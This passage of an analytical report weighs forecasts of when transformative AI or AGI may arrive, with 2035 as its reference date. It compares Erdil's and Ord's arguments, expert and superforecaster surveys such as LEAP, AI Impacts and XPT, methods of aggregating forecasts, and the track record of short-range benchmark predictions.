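The revenue argument begins with the wages AI would replace. Jobs that people can do from home account for about $7.4 trillion a year in American wages, and Erdil estimated about $20 trillion worldwide. He asked when the revenue of the chip company NVIDIA would reach that level. If revenue kept growing exponentially at its existing rate, it would take seven or eight years. It would take centuries if revenue followed a straight line through the figures since early 2023, which adds $20 billion of annual revenue each quarter. He preferred a path between the two, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling of revenue.

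The result depends heavily on that percentage, as a simplified version shows. Suppose revenue has to double seven times, as it would to grow from about $160 billion to $20 trillion, and the first doubling takes a year. If growth never slows, the seven doublings take seven years. If the growth rate falls by 10% with each doubling, they take ten years, and if it falls by 20%, they take 15. Erdil's 30% gives 26 years with these round numbers, somewhat longer than his own median. A fall of 50%, which means linear growth, gives 127 years.

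On this calculation, putting 30% on the next ten years implies about a 30% chance that growth slows by no more than a tenth with each doubling, or that something else makes up for the slowdown. Erdil expected growth to slow more than that because of the history of the internet. The industry's revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000. One industry is weak evidence for choosing between a 10% and a 30% slowdown per doubling. Even if the error around 30% is equally likely to go in either direction, the forecast is right-skewed, because a 10% slowdown would bring the date forward by 16 years and a 50% slowdown would delay it by a century.

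Erdil reached a similar date by comparing computers with brains. All of NVIDIA's data-centre chips together could perform about 4 × 10^21 operations per second at the end of 2024. All human brains perform about 10^25, on the rough guess that each performs 10^15. After 20 more years of falling prices, $10 trillion a year could buy about ten times the human total. Erdil treats the end of that period as a reasonable default date for AI work to overtake human work in economic importance, because he expects early AI workers to need at least as much computation as the people they replace. If they needed only a hundredth as much, the argument would allow a considerably earlier date.

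### Ord's case for a broad forecast

Ord's 2026 essay for Forethought argues that people should hold broad timelines rather than short or long ones. His own forecast, which has a median of 2038, is skewed towards late dates on a log scale. Its early figures fit a log-normal distribution with a sigma of about 1.1, while its 90% point, 100 years away, fits a sigma of about 1.6. The distribution fitted to the early figures gives roughly a 41% chance by the end of 2035. Keeping the same sigma but moving the median to 19 years away would lower that chance to about 24%.

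Ord begins with the disagreement among informed people, who come from different fields and have evidence and rules of thumb that no single person is well placed to judge. If you make a narrow forecast, you assume that almost none of the people who disagree with you see the matter more clearly than you do. Ord considers this unreasonable because about half the time they do.

He adds that most of these people already have broad forecasts. Even Kokotajlo gives a 24% chance that AI will not match top human experts until after the next two presidential terms end in January 2037. One of Ord's readers pointed out that Kokotajlo's 80% interval for superintelligence runs from 2027 to 2195, and Lifland's from 2028 to 2165.

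The three forecasts in the 2023 dialogue can be used to estimate how much each argument contributes. They centre on waits of 4, 13 and 40 years, which are almost evenly spaced on a log scale, each about three times the one before. Ord observes that the forecasts have the same kind of shape, stretched differently, so this estimate assumes that each is log-normal with Erdil's sigma of 1.46. The variance of an equal mixture is the average variance within the forecasts plus the variance between their centres, or 2.13 + 0.88 = 3.01, which gives a sigma of 1.74. About 70% of the variance comes from uncertainty that the forecasters acknowledged individually, and the other 30% comes from the disagreement among them.

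That mixture also resembles a forecast with a median in 2045. At the time of the dialogue between the three, it would have given about a 49% chance by the end of 2035. If AI cannot replace 99% of remote jobs by the end of 2026, Kokotajlo's forecast loses much of its weight and Erdil's gains weight, because Kokotajlo's gave a 43% chance of this happening by then. The median then moves to mid-2044, and the chance by the end of 2035 falls to 35%. A narrower curve for Kokotajlo, with a sigma of 1, would give a median of 2041 and a chance of about 40% by the end of 2035. Averaging experts' forecasts can thus produce a late median along with a large left tail from those who expect faster progress.

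Ord's two arguments may count some of the same uncertainty twice. If Kokotajlo had already widened his forecast to account for the views of people like Erdil, mixing it with Erdil's would add that disagreement again. The risk is smaller when forecasters report what they believed before considering other people's opinions, but few say whether they have done this.

In an interview recorded in July 2026, Ord gave the same median and interval. He could not rule out transformative AI within nine months, though he thought it unlikely. He gave several reasons to expect a longer wait. AI keeps mastering benchmarks, but nobody knows how many more abilities AGI would need beyond those the current benchmarks test. The fastest recent gains have come in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check answers automatically and the system can practise on a huge scale, but most work can't be checked this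 way.

Ord also suggested that a superintelligent system might at first be like a brilliant graduate, without the experience that comes from living through business cycles or rare crises. Running more copies could not supply experience of events that had not happened yet. He guessed that this would add six months to 20 years, depending on the job. The delay affects his forecast because his milestone requires AI to be doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. If scaling has not produced extremely powerful systems by the early or mid-2030s, he thinks the field may need new ideas. This is one reason his hazard rate falls after that.

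### Replies to Ord

One reader accepted Ord's main claim but did not think that expert disagreement should change their own numbers much. They gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and 50% within five. Deferring to other experts widened this forecast slightly and made its median slightly later. But it also raised the chance of very early arrival, because some experts they respected expected AI even sooner. The reader usually published the version with little deference, to keep forecasters from copying one another and mistaking the result for independent agreement.

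If someone with a median in the 2040s deferred to the well-known forecasters in this debate, their chance of transformative AI by 2035 would rise, because most of those forecasters have earlier medians. It would fall only if the person gave considerable weight to economists or other outsiders who think AI will take a century, and few of those outsiders have published distributions to average.

Other readers objected that Ord's milestones were too vague to forecast. His essay mentions AI that could take over from humanity, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the rate of technological progress. One reader expected people to argue for years over whether AI had reached the takeover threshold, as they already do over AGI. Another thought that the ability to take over might come years after the other two, in which case a forecaster would need a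 separate distribution for each. A third replied that once AI had made half of people unemployable and doubled the rate of progress, conceptual work on algorithms would probably be over 100 times as fast, and wildly superhuman AI would soon follow.

Ord agreed that the milestones were vague and could be reached at different times. He wanted to estimate the deadline for making AI safe, and he knew of no precise definition that would suit that purpose. The 99% test for remote jobs is easier to measure, but the result could depend on a few jobs that society reserves for humans because of legal responsibility or personal trust. This is a fair defence for someone planning their work, but his 41% is still hard to compare with other people's figures, since the most demanding reading of his milestone could be met years after the least demanding one.

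The reader who had given 50% within five years thought that, even with a broad forecast, most people working on AI risk should concentrate on early arrival, because the danger is greatest then and it is easier to plan for a world that still looks familiar. They also expected work aimed at early arrival to be more useful if AI came late than work aimed at late arrival would be if AI came early. Ord worries that too many people in the field are already betting on early arrival, although he thinks governments give it too little attention. A book or a new organisation might take five years to have an effect, but by his numbers the chance that AI arrives first reduces its expected value by only about 20%.

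On Ord's distribution, transformative AI is four times as likely to come after the next five years as during them. Work that helps only if AI comes early must therefore do four times as much good in that case to be worth as much as work that helps only if it comes later. For somebody who gives 50% to the next five years, the two are worth the same if they do equal good. Two people who agree on every probability could still choose different work if they disagree about how much more a person can achieve if AI comes early.

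## Surveys and panels, and how their early forecasts turned out

Surveys include AI researchers and skilled general forecasters who don't work on AI timelines, which corrects for some of the selection bias among individuals who publish full distributions. But a survey's estimate for 2035 depends heavily on how the organisers word the question and combine the answers.

### The LEAP panel in 2026

Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) an eighth round of questions. The panelists estimated the probability that more than half of them would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then estimated the year this would happen, assuming it did. The questions used the panel's strict definition of AGI, given earlier, but a footnote in the institute's summary describes a higher bar, "top human performance".

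The median expert gave an 80% chance of such agreement before 2100. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The estimated chance of AGI by 2035 depends on which curve one fits to these answers. Counted from the end of 2026, the experts' 25% point is 13 years away and their median is 24 years away. A log-normal distribution through both points has a sigma of 0.91 and gives a 14% chance by the end of 2035, assuming AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives an overall chance of 11%.

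| Curve | Chance by end of 2035 if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| Log-normal through the 25% and 50% points | 14% | 11% |
| Log-normal through the 25% and 75% points | 13% | 10% |
| Log-logistic through the 25% and 50% points | 15% | 12% |
| Straight line from the end of 2026 to the 25% point | 17% | 14% |
| Log-normal through the 25% and 50% points, after a minimum delay of five years | 11% | 9% |

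The overall median is around 2057, including the 20% chance of no agreement this century. That is 12 years later than in the running example, but most of these curves still give a chance of 10% or more by 2035. If the superforecasters' distribution is as wide as the experts', their earlier median gives an overall chance of 14%.

These are medians of separate answers, and no single panelist may hold all of them. Suppose three people give AGI a 60%, 80% and 95% chance of arriving this century and, in the same order, a 14%, 2% and 30% chance of arriving by 2035 if it arrives this century. Multiplying the two medians, 80% and 14%, gives 11%. But the three people's overall chances of AGI by 2035 are 8%, 2% and 29%, with a median of 8%. An error of that size is enough to move the LEAP figure across 10%.

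The panel also answered a question closer to transformative AI. Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale ranks technologies by their effect on society, with electricity at Level 8, agriculture at Level 9 and the rise of humans at Level 10. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that AI would rank at Level 9 by 2040 and an 11% chance that it would rank at Level 10, for a 35% chance of an impact at least as large as agriculture's. If the yearly chance is constant, 35% by the end of 2040 implies 24% by the end of 2035. Even if the yearly chance rises as steeply as in the earlier forecast with four equal stages, the figure for 2035 is 13%.

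So the experts appear to think AI could transform society without meeting the panel's strict definition of AGI. But part of the gap exists because the 35% is an average and the AGI figures are medians.

### Forecasting what a panel will say

The LEAP panelists were estimating when most of them will agree that AGI exists, which could be before it exists or some time after. Suppose a panelist sees a 10% chance of AGI by 2035, an 80% chance that the panel would recognise it by then if it exists, and a 5% chance that the panel would wrongly declare it if it doesn't. Their forecast for the panel agreeing by 2035 should be 8% plus 4.5%, or 12.5%. If they instead expect the panel always to be right but to take three years to agree, their forecast should be their chance of AGI by the end of 2032.

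An earlier round of LEAP led to a dispute over this kind of wording. In summer 2025, the institute asked what percentage of panelists would say at the end of 2030 that "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" progress best matched the state of AI. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute's report presented as the experts' probability of rapid progress.

The pseudonymous blogger titotal objected that a share of panelists is not a probability. Someone who gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and trusts every panelist to recognise it, expects the share who report it to be either 100% or 0%. Their mean forecast is 23%, but their median is 0%, and which is the better answer depends on the scoring rule.

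Asking for the probability of a "rapid" verdict would not have fully solved the problem. In an example from titotal, a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks the panel would recognise it 90% of the time if it happened and wrongly see it 20% of the time if it didn't. This forecaster should give a "rapid" verdict a 36% chance, well above their estimate for rapid progress itself.

A comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute corrected its report, so that the 23% now describes a share of panelists. The institute's researcher Ezra Karger still defended asking about the panel. People in 2030 may disagree about how fast AI has progressed, but anyone can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. titotal agreed that questions need to be scorable, but wanted the institute to also ask people directly for their own view. At least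 one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and others probably did too.

Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the error, also objected that the "slow" scenario already included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030. Respondents who expected less had no suitable option, and the ambitious baseline may have made fast progress seem more normal to them.

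The 2026 question about AGI is better because the panelists gave the probability of a majority and did not have to reduce a range of possible shares to one number. Their answers still combine beliefs about AI with beliefs about the panel. A false declaration would raise the 2035 figure and a delay in agreeing would lower it, so there is no obvious correction.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues four times since 2016. In the 2023 survey, discussed earlier, the median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that respondents gave a 10% chance of reaching that milestone by 2027. For the automation of all occupations, they gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a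 50% chance by 2116.

AI Impacts also varied the form of the answer, asking half the respondents for years and the other half for probabilities. Adamczewski published the raw answers, so all four versions of the question can be compared. The values in the last column below are linear interpolations between the median answers, counting from October 2023.

| Milestone | What respondents estimated | Median answers | Chance by end of 2035 |
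|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | Years | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20 | 29% |
| Every task | Probabilities | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 | 14% |
| All occupations | Years | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70 | 3% |
| All occupations | Probabilities | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 | under 1% |

If machines cannot do every task by the end of 2026, the first two figures fall to about 24% and 12%. Asking about occupations instead of tasks changes the forecasts more than the form of the answer does. Still, the form alone halves the chance for tasks and doubles the median wait from 20 years to 40, since people who estimated probabilities gave 50% only at the 40-year mark.

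The same thing happened with narrower milestones. The median answer among people who estimated probabilities was a 50% chance that AI could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043, but about 85% of those who estimated years put the 50% point at 2043 or earlier. It is hard to say which question format better captures what people believe. Respondents asked to give a year for a 10% chance would feel a little foolish answering "never within my lifetime", but those asked for the probability ten years from now can easily write 0%.

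AI Impacts fitted a gamma curve to each respondent's answers and then averaged the curves, but some of the curves missed the respondent's 10% point badly. In one case that Adamczewski examined, the odds at that point were wrong by a factor of 13, enough to turn a stated 10% into either 59% or less than 1%.

Averaging affects the survey's overall results more than fitting does. The median answers put a 10% chance of AI being able to do all occupations at 2063 or 2073, depending on the form of the question, but the published 10% date is 2037. Most of that difference comes from a minority who gave much higher probabilities. Among people who estimated probabilities, the median chance that AI could do all occupations within ten years was 0%, and the mean was 6%.

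Adamczewski treated tasks and occupations as two wordings of one question and gave them equal weight. Taking the median of the individual curves, he got a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. A straight line from 2023 to the 20% point gives just under 10% by 2035, and the true curve is probably lower at that date because so many respondents assigned almost no probability to the early years. But the middle half of respondents' estimates for 2048 ranged from 1% to 60%. Of the seven recent articles he checked that cited the survey's dates, six gave only the earlier dates, for tasks.

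*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports median answers from 2016 of 50, 100 and 200 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of automating all labour. These are evenly spaced on a log scale and correspond to a sigma of 0.54. A forecast with that sigma and a median of 19 years would give an 8% chance by 2035. The 2023 answers on occupations have a similarly narrow left tail.

### The fourth survey

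AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the respondents as people who had published at top AI venues. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio, the median date for AI being able to do every task had moved from 2047 to 2042, while the date for it being able to do all occupations was 2098. The two wordings still produced answers 56 years apart, and the researchers who ran the survey could not fully explain the gap.

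The median date for tasks has moved earlier in every round. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reported a median of 2061 in 2016 and 2059 in 2022. Over the four rounds, the median wait fell from 45 years to 37, 24 and then 18. If the tasks forecast kept its 2023 shape and only became shorter, the chance of reaching the milestone by the end of 2035 would be about 28%, assuming it has not been reached by the end of 2026.

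That figure is only a guide, because the survey reached a narrow group. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%. It removed some replies because the invitation had gone to the wrong person. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since their employers now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts found its names. People outside those companies may know less about the newest systems.

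Another bias could work in the opposite direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. The answers were also more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them.

A much smaller poll shows how far a looser definition can bring the dates forward. In October 2026, Cybernews asked 103 researchers when AI would do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% said such a system already existed and another 44% expected one within five years. About 52% also thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% of the sample must have believed that the breakthrough had already happened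 or would happen soon. The poll is too small to be good evidence about dates.

### Superforecasters in 2022 and 2026

Superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) gave AGI little chance of arriving early. In 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. One question was when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, reports that between 27 and 32 superforecasters answered it, with median probabilities of 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100.

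A straight line between the first two points gives a 6% chance by the end of 2035, and a log-normal through them gives 4%. As with Davidson's prior, the chance is low because the median is late. The forecast's overall median is around 2077. With the same log-normal width but a median 19 years away, the chance by 2035 would be 18%.

A second XPT question concerned a single system that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn a difficult Atari game. The superforecasters gave a median of 2060, with a 5% chance by 2035 and a 95% chance by 2120. The experts gave a median of 2046, with a 5% chance by 2029 and a 95% chance by 2097. The experts' median is almost the same as in the running example, and a log-normal distribution through their 5% and 50% dates gives about a 20% chance by the end of 2035.

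The XPT forecasters' answers also depended on wording. In a follow-up survey, superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, with AGI defined as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour or have an equally profound effect. In the tournament, they had given a 20.5% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. The definitions differ enough that both answers could be reasonable.

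Another pair of answers is harder to defend. The follow-up survey defined transformative AI as any scenario in which world output in one year exceeds its previous peak by 15%, and the superforecasters gave this a median chance of 3.8% by 2070. When the institute asked about the same growth without mentioning AI, the superforecasters' median was 3% by 2100. The experts were more inconsistent, with medians of 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100. If everyone had answered consistently, the medians for 2100 would have been at least as high as those for 2070, because the longer period includes the shorter one. Evidently, the label "transformative AI" can change small probabilities in these surveys by several percentage points.

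Superforecasters as a group have become less sceptical since 2022. Their 2026 LEAP answers imply about a 14% chance by 2035, compared with 4% to 6% in the XPT, and more than 40% by 2050, compared with 20.5%. The comparison is rough because the two exercises had different definitions and participants. But LEAP also asked the same people twice, nine months apart, about AI's impact in 2040. The superforecasters' average expected level on Silver's scale rose from 7.50 to 7.89, while the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

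Not all skilled forecasters agreed with the XPT group at the time. In January 2023, the forecasting team Samotsvety estimated a 31% chance that by 2030 an AI could pass an adversarial Turing test against a top-5% human with access to experts. This milestone was easier than AGI in some respects, but the definition probably doesn't explain the whole difference between 1% and 31%.

### How averaging changes the early years

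Suppose four experts give a 2%, 2%, 2% and 60% chance of transformative AI by 2035. Their median is 2%, and their arithmetic mean is 16.5%. A third method, the geometric mean of odds, gives about 6%. It converts each probability to odds, takes the fourth root of their product and converts the result back to a probability. The same four answers can therefore give a narrow or a wide left tail, depending on which method the organiser uses.

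The arithmetic mean makes sense if one of the experts probably understands the problem better than the others and nobody can tell which. It is the mixture described earlier, with equal weights. But it barely distinguishes between small probabilities. Adamczewski compares two people who say 1% and 10% with two who say 0.1% and 10%. The arithmetic mean is about 5% for both pairs, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%.

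The geometric mean is better if the person who says 0.1% has a good reason for being ten times as doubtful as the person who says 1%, but much worse if the first person is just overconfident. A single answer of exactly 0% also reduces the result to zero if nobody says 100%. Many respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave 0% or 100%, so Adamczewski could use this method only after replacing extreme answers with milder ones. He found that the arithmetic mean was roughly equivalent to a geometric mean with probabilities below 10% raised to 10% and those above 90% lowered to 90%. This is a drastic change for anyone trying to measure a left tail of less than 10%.

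The median limits the effect of a few extreme answers, but it also discards the views of the minority who expect early arrival. In every case Adamczewski plotted, the median curve started below the mean curve and later overtook it. He chose the median mainly for convenience, since it gives the same result whether one combines probabilities or years, and he had very low confidence that it was an improvement.

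No method is neutral when the true probability is small. A probability cannot go below zero, so careless answers raise a small mean more easily than they lower it. If 95% of respondents say 2% and the other 5% misread the question and say 50%, the mean is 4.4%. A sceptic can reasonably suspect a similar effect in the AI Impacts survey, where the questions were long and respondents were not paid for accuracy. Such errors are a less plausible explanation for the answers of a minority that has studied AI timelines for years and can explain its reasoning.

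Forecasts within these groups differ widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2025 LEAP question about whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, by 2040. One quarter of the experts gave this an 81% chance and another quarter gave it only 30%, so a single middle figure represents neither view.

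### Short-range forecasts and their results

Forecasts for 2035 can't be scored yet, but some forecasts about AI over a year or two can. In late 2025, the median expert on the LEAP panel expected the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

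That was a large error, though perhaps smaller than four years of progress in a few weeks would suggest. A reader pointed out that the score came from only 15 problems. When the panelists made their forecasts, the four leading models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five. Five successes out of 15 are compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 58%, so the forecast for 2026 was very probably too low, but it is unclear by how much.

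The institute had seen experts and superforecasters underestimate AI progress before, on the benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuaLITY, which test mathematics, general knowledge and comprehension of long texts.

LEAP panelists also predicted METR's 80% time horizon, the length of tasks that AI completes with 80% success. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026. For the end of the year, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's forecast for December and 24 minutes short of the superforecasters'.

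The same panelists' longer forecasts also look slow. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. Getting there from 3.1 hours takes 1.4 more doublings. If that took until the end of 2030, each doubling would last more than three years, whereas Kokotajlo estimated that the horizon had recently been doubling every four months. Progress could slow that much, but the experts would have to have correctly predicted a sharp slowdown soon after misjudging the current pace.

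Metaculus's median forecast for a weak form of AGI was 2028 in October 2022, according to Hadshar, and was still August 2028 in Metaculus's question list of July 2026. The median for a stronger form moved from 2040 to October 2032. These forecasters expected rapid progress on the easier milestone from the beginning, and they have not pushed their date back in nearly four years.

### Forecasts that proved too fast

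AI research has a long history of optimistic predictions that failed, and some XPT teams cited this history as a reason for their late dates. Recent forecasters who expect fast progress have also been too optimistic. For the 2025 AI Digest survey, members of the AI Futures Project predicted end-of-year benchmark scores and other measures. Jonas Vollmer overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Kokotajlo and his colleague Thomas Larsen overestimated progress on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering.

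Vollmer, Larsen and Kokotajlo still did well overall, coming 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 forecasters. Kokotajlo was eighth among the 138 who had answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model. They did particularly well on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark on which AI improved faster than the average forecaster expected, and on public concern about AI, which grew more slowly than expected. But the project named only the staff who agreed to publish their results, and people with poor scores may have been less willing to agree. The benchmarks also suit their way of thinking, as Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the survey as a way to track something like the worldview of *AI 2027*, in which automated AI research leads to a surge in capabilities.

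Kokotajlo later came to think his 2027 median for AGI was too early. His revision does not yet show that the forecast was wrong, because a 2027 median leaves a 50% chance that AGI arrives later.

### Overconfidence in the forecasts themselves

Some errors can be seen before the outcome is known. *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* (Grilo, 2025) reproduced Adamczewski's results, and a commenter noticed that at least a quarter of the respondents had a 100% chance of full automation by 2103. Grilo agreed that this was far too confident. He thought people might write 0% for a very small probability, but that it would be strange to write 100% and mean 90%.

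Some of this certainty may come from curves fitted to less extreme answers, but Adamczewski found that many respondents had entered 0% or 100% themselves. People who are certain about an unprecedented technology almost 80 years ahead have probably also made their distributions too narrow for other years, including the early ones.

Correcting for intervals that are too narrow can more than double a forecaster's probability of transformative AI by 2035. A forecaster with a median of 19 years and a log-normal sigma of 0.5 gives it a 7% chance. If events fall inside this person's 80% intervals only 60% of the time, with misses equally common on both sides, a sigma of 0.76 would have made the intervals accurate. That wider sigma raises the chance by 2035 to 16%. A forecaster whose stated sigma is already 1.5 has much less to correct.

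### What the errors imply for 2035

Forecasters should widen their distributions if they underestimate progress about as often as they overestimate it and miss by more than their intervals allowed, but move their medians if nearly all their errors are in one direction. Forecasters have erred in both directions, but the direction tended to differ by group. LEAP experts, whose AGI dates are late, underestimated progress on the benchmarks described here, while the forecasters who overestimated it on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench had early AGI dates.

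Someone with a median in 2045 has more in common with the LEAP experts. For that person, the record mostly supports an earlier median and, to a lesser extent, a wider distribution. Either change raises the chance of transformative AI by 2035. In the LEAP forecast, moving the conditional median from 24 years away to 19 raises the overall chance from 11% to 16%. Keeping the median at 24 years and increasing sigma from 0.91 to 1.1 raises it to 15%.

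Both changes assume that forecasters who misjudge benchmarks will also misjudge transformative AI, and a sceptic can dispute that. If AI improves fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answers, as Ord noted, a forecaster could badly underestimate a programming score and still be right that AI will struggle with the rest of a job.

How far a forecaster should revise after a benchmark surprise depends on how much more likely the surprise is if transformative AI is near. Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2035, then sees a surprise that is twice as likely if the AI arrives by then as if it does not. The odds rise from 1:9 to 2:9, or a probability of 18%. If the surprise is only 1.2 times as likely, the probability rises to 12%. Several benchmark surprises in the same year do not justify repeating this calculation for each, because the same few models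 and training methods produced most of them.

The institute hopes to identify the panelists who are most accurate on short-range questions and then look at their beliefs about other subjects. That would be more informative than counting surprises. If the panelists who foresaw the recent scores also give earlier dates for AGI, a sceptic would have a reason to defer to them, but if their dates are the same as everyone else's, skill at predicting benchmarks probably has little to do with this disagreement. Even then, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out, no expert has a track record on AGI itself.

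Such a record will build up slowly. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 1% chance by 2030 and another gives it 31%. If AGI arrives by then, the evidence will favour the second forecaster by 31 to 1. If it doesn't, the evidence will favour the first by only 99 to 69, or about 1.4 to 1, which would hardly change anyone's mind about which of them to trust on 2035.

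## What would justify a chance below ten percent by 2035

Some forecasters give AI far less than a 10% chance of transforming the world by 2035, and a few give it almost none. Most of them have a very late median or use a very demanding milestone, so someone whose median for transformative AI is 2045 can use their arguments but not their probabilities.

### Forecasts below ten percent

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, put the chance at 0.4%. Their milestone is AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They consider this a much higher bar than expensive superhuman AGI or cheap but uneven AGI.

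In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debate an even stricter milestone, AI that could maintain and expand itself if every human died. Timothy B. Lee, who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots, gives this less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, with a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. A log-normal forecast with 10% at 20 years and 50% at 50 years gives under 1% for the next nine years. But Cotra recalls him writing that he would not be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years. He also agrees that AI could direct a society of willing humans a decade or more before robots could replace them. His low figure is mostly about machinery, so it is weak evidence about when AI could do remote work.

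The economist Robin Hanson thinks AGI probably won't arrive until 2150. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said it was at least one century away and perhaps several. If the median is 2150 and the yearly chance is constant, the chance by 2035 is about 5%. Hanson left physics for AI research in 1983 because new demonstrations convinced him that machines were close to human-level thinking. He now points out that such demonstrations have appeared in every decade since 1950.

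In *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, Bouchard (2025) gives the lowest probabilities, with less than a 0.1% chance of AGI by the end of 2032 and less than 0.02% by the end of 2034. Bouchard states no median but allows that the missing knowledge might take much longer than a century.

None of these forecasters has stated a median in the 2040s. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who gave AGI a 1% chance by 2030, had an overall median around 2077. Anyone arguing for both a 2045 median and a small chance by 2035 therefore has to use arguments that other people make for later dates.

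Doubt about whether transformative AI will ever arrive has to be large to bring the chance by 2035 below ten percent. If a forecaster would otherwise say 28% by 2035, a 20% chance of "never" reduces that to 22%. Reducing it to 10% takes a 64% chance of "never", and the forecast then has no median year because AI is more likely than not never to arrive.

### How much confidence an argument needs

Suppose a forecaster would give a 3% chance by 2035 if a particular argument is right, and 28% otherwise. The 28% comes from a constant hazard rate with a 19-year median. If the forecaster's confidence in the argument is c, their overall chance is 3c + 28(1 − c) percent, which is below 10% only when c is more than 72%.

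More generally, suppose the chance of transformative AI by 2035 is a percent if the argument is right and b percent if it is wrong. For the overall chance to be below ten percent, the probability c that the argument is right must exceed (b − 10) / (b − a).

| Chance by 2035 if the argument is wrong | Argument implies 0% | Argument implies 3% | Argument implies 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41% (Ord's forecast) | 76% | 82% | 91% |
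| 34% (compute-based example) | 71% | 77% | 89% |
| 28% (constant hazard) | 64% | 72% | 86% |
| 17% (half weight on the compute-based example) | 41% | 50% | 70% |
| 11% (LEAP experts) | 9% | 13% | 25% |
| 8% (Davidson's prior) | none | none | none |

The right-hand column is the most relevant to arguments that AI will take longer, because they rarely make arrival by 2035 impossible. If such an argument leaves a 7% chance, the forecaster in the 28% row has to be 86% sure of it to get below 10%. That forecaster could reach Bouchard's 0.02% only with an argument that rules out early AGI completely and has less than a one in a thousand chance of being wrong.

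In the last row, the forecaster needs no special argument but has to explain why recent evidence has hardly changed their estimate. Evidence only 1.3 times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2035 as if it doesn't would raise an 8% chance to 10%. Davidson's prior left about 4% for 2027 to 2035, and raising that to 10% would require evidence 2.7 times as likely.

### Missing breakthroughs

Bouchard's central claim is that general intelligence requires learning quickly from little data, and that current AI can't do this. AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, needed 60,000 years of simulated play to reach the top league. A professional who played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have 23 years of practice, so people learn the game over 2,500 times as fast.

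Bouchard argues that scaling cannot make up the difference. Ord calculates that repeating the scale-up of reinforcement learning that companies had already done would take five times the electricity the world generates. AI systems do not learn from video in the way they learn from text, and for much skilled work, such as psychotherapy, there are almost no recordings to train on. Many jobs also change faster than a system that learns slowly could follow, and language models generalise poorly even where they have plenty of data.

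If three of these problems each had a 40% chance of being solved by 2035 and were independent, the chance of solving all three would be 6.4%. If one idea would solve all three, the chance would be 40%. A forecaster who finds these two cases equally likely should say 23%. Several of Bouchard's obstacles look like one problem. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person would not need thousands of psychotherapy transcripts, and it could keep up with a changing job. The earlier forecast with four stages in sequence was as low as 9.9% only because each stage took separate time.

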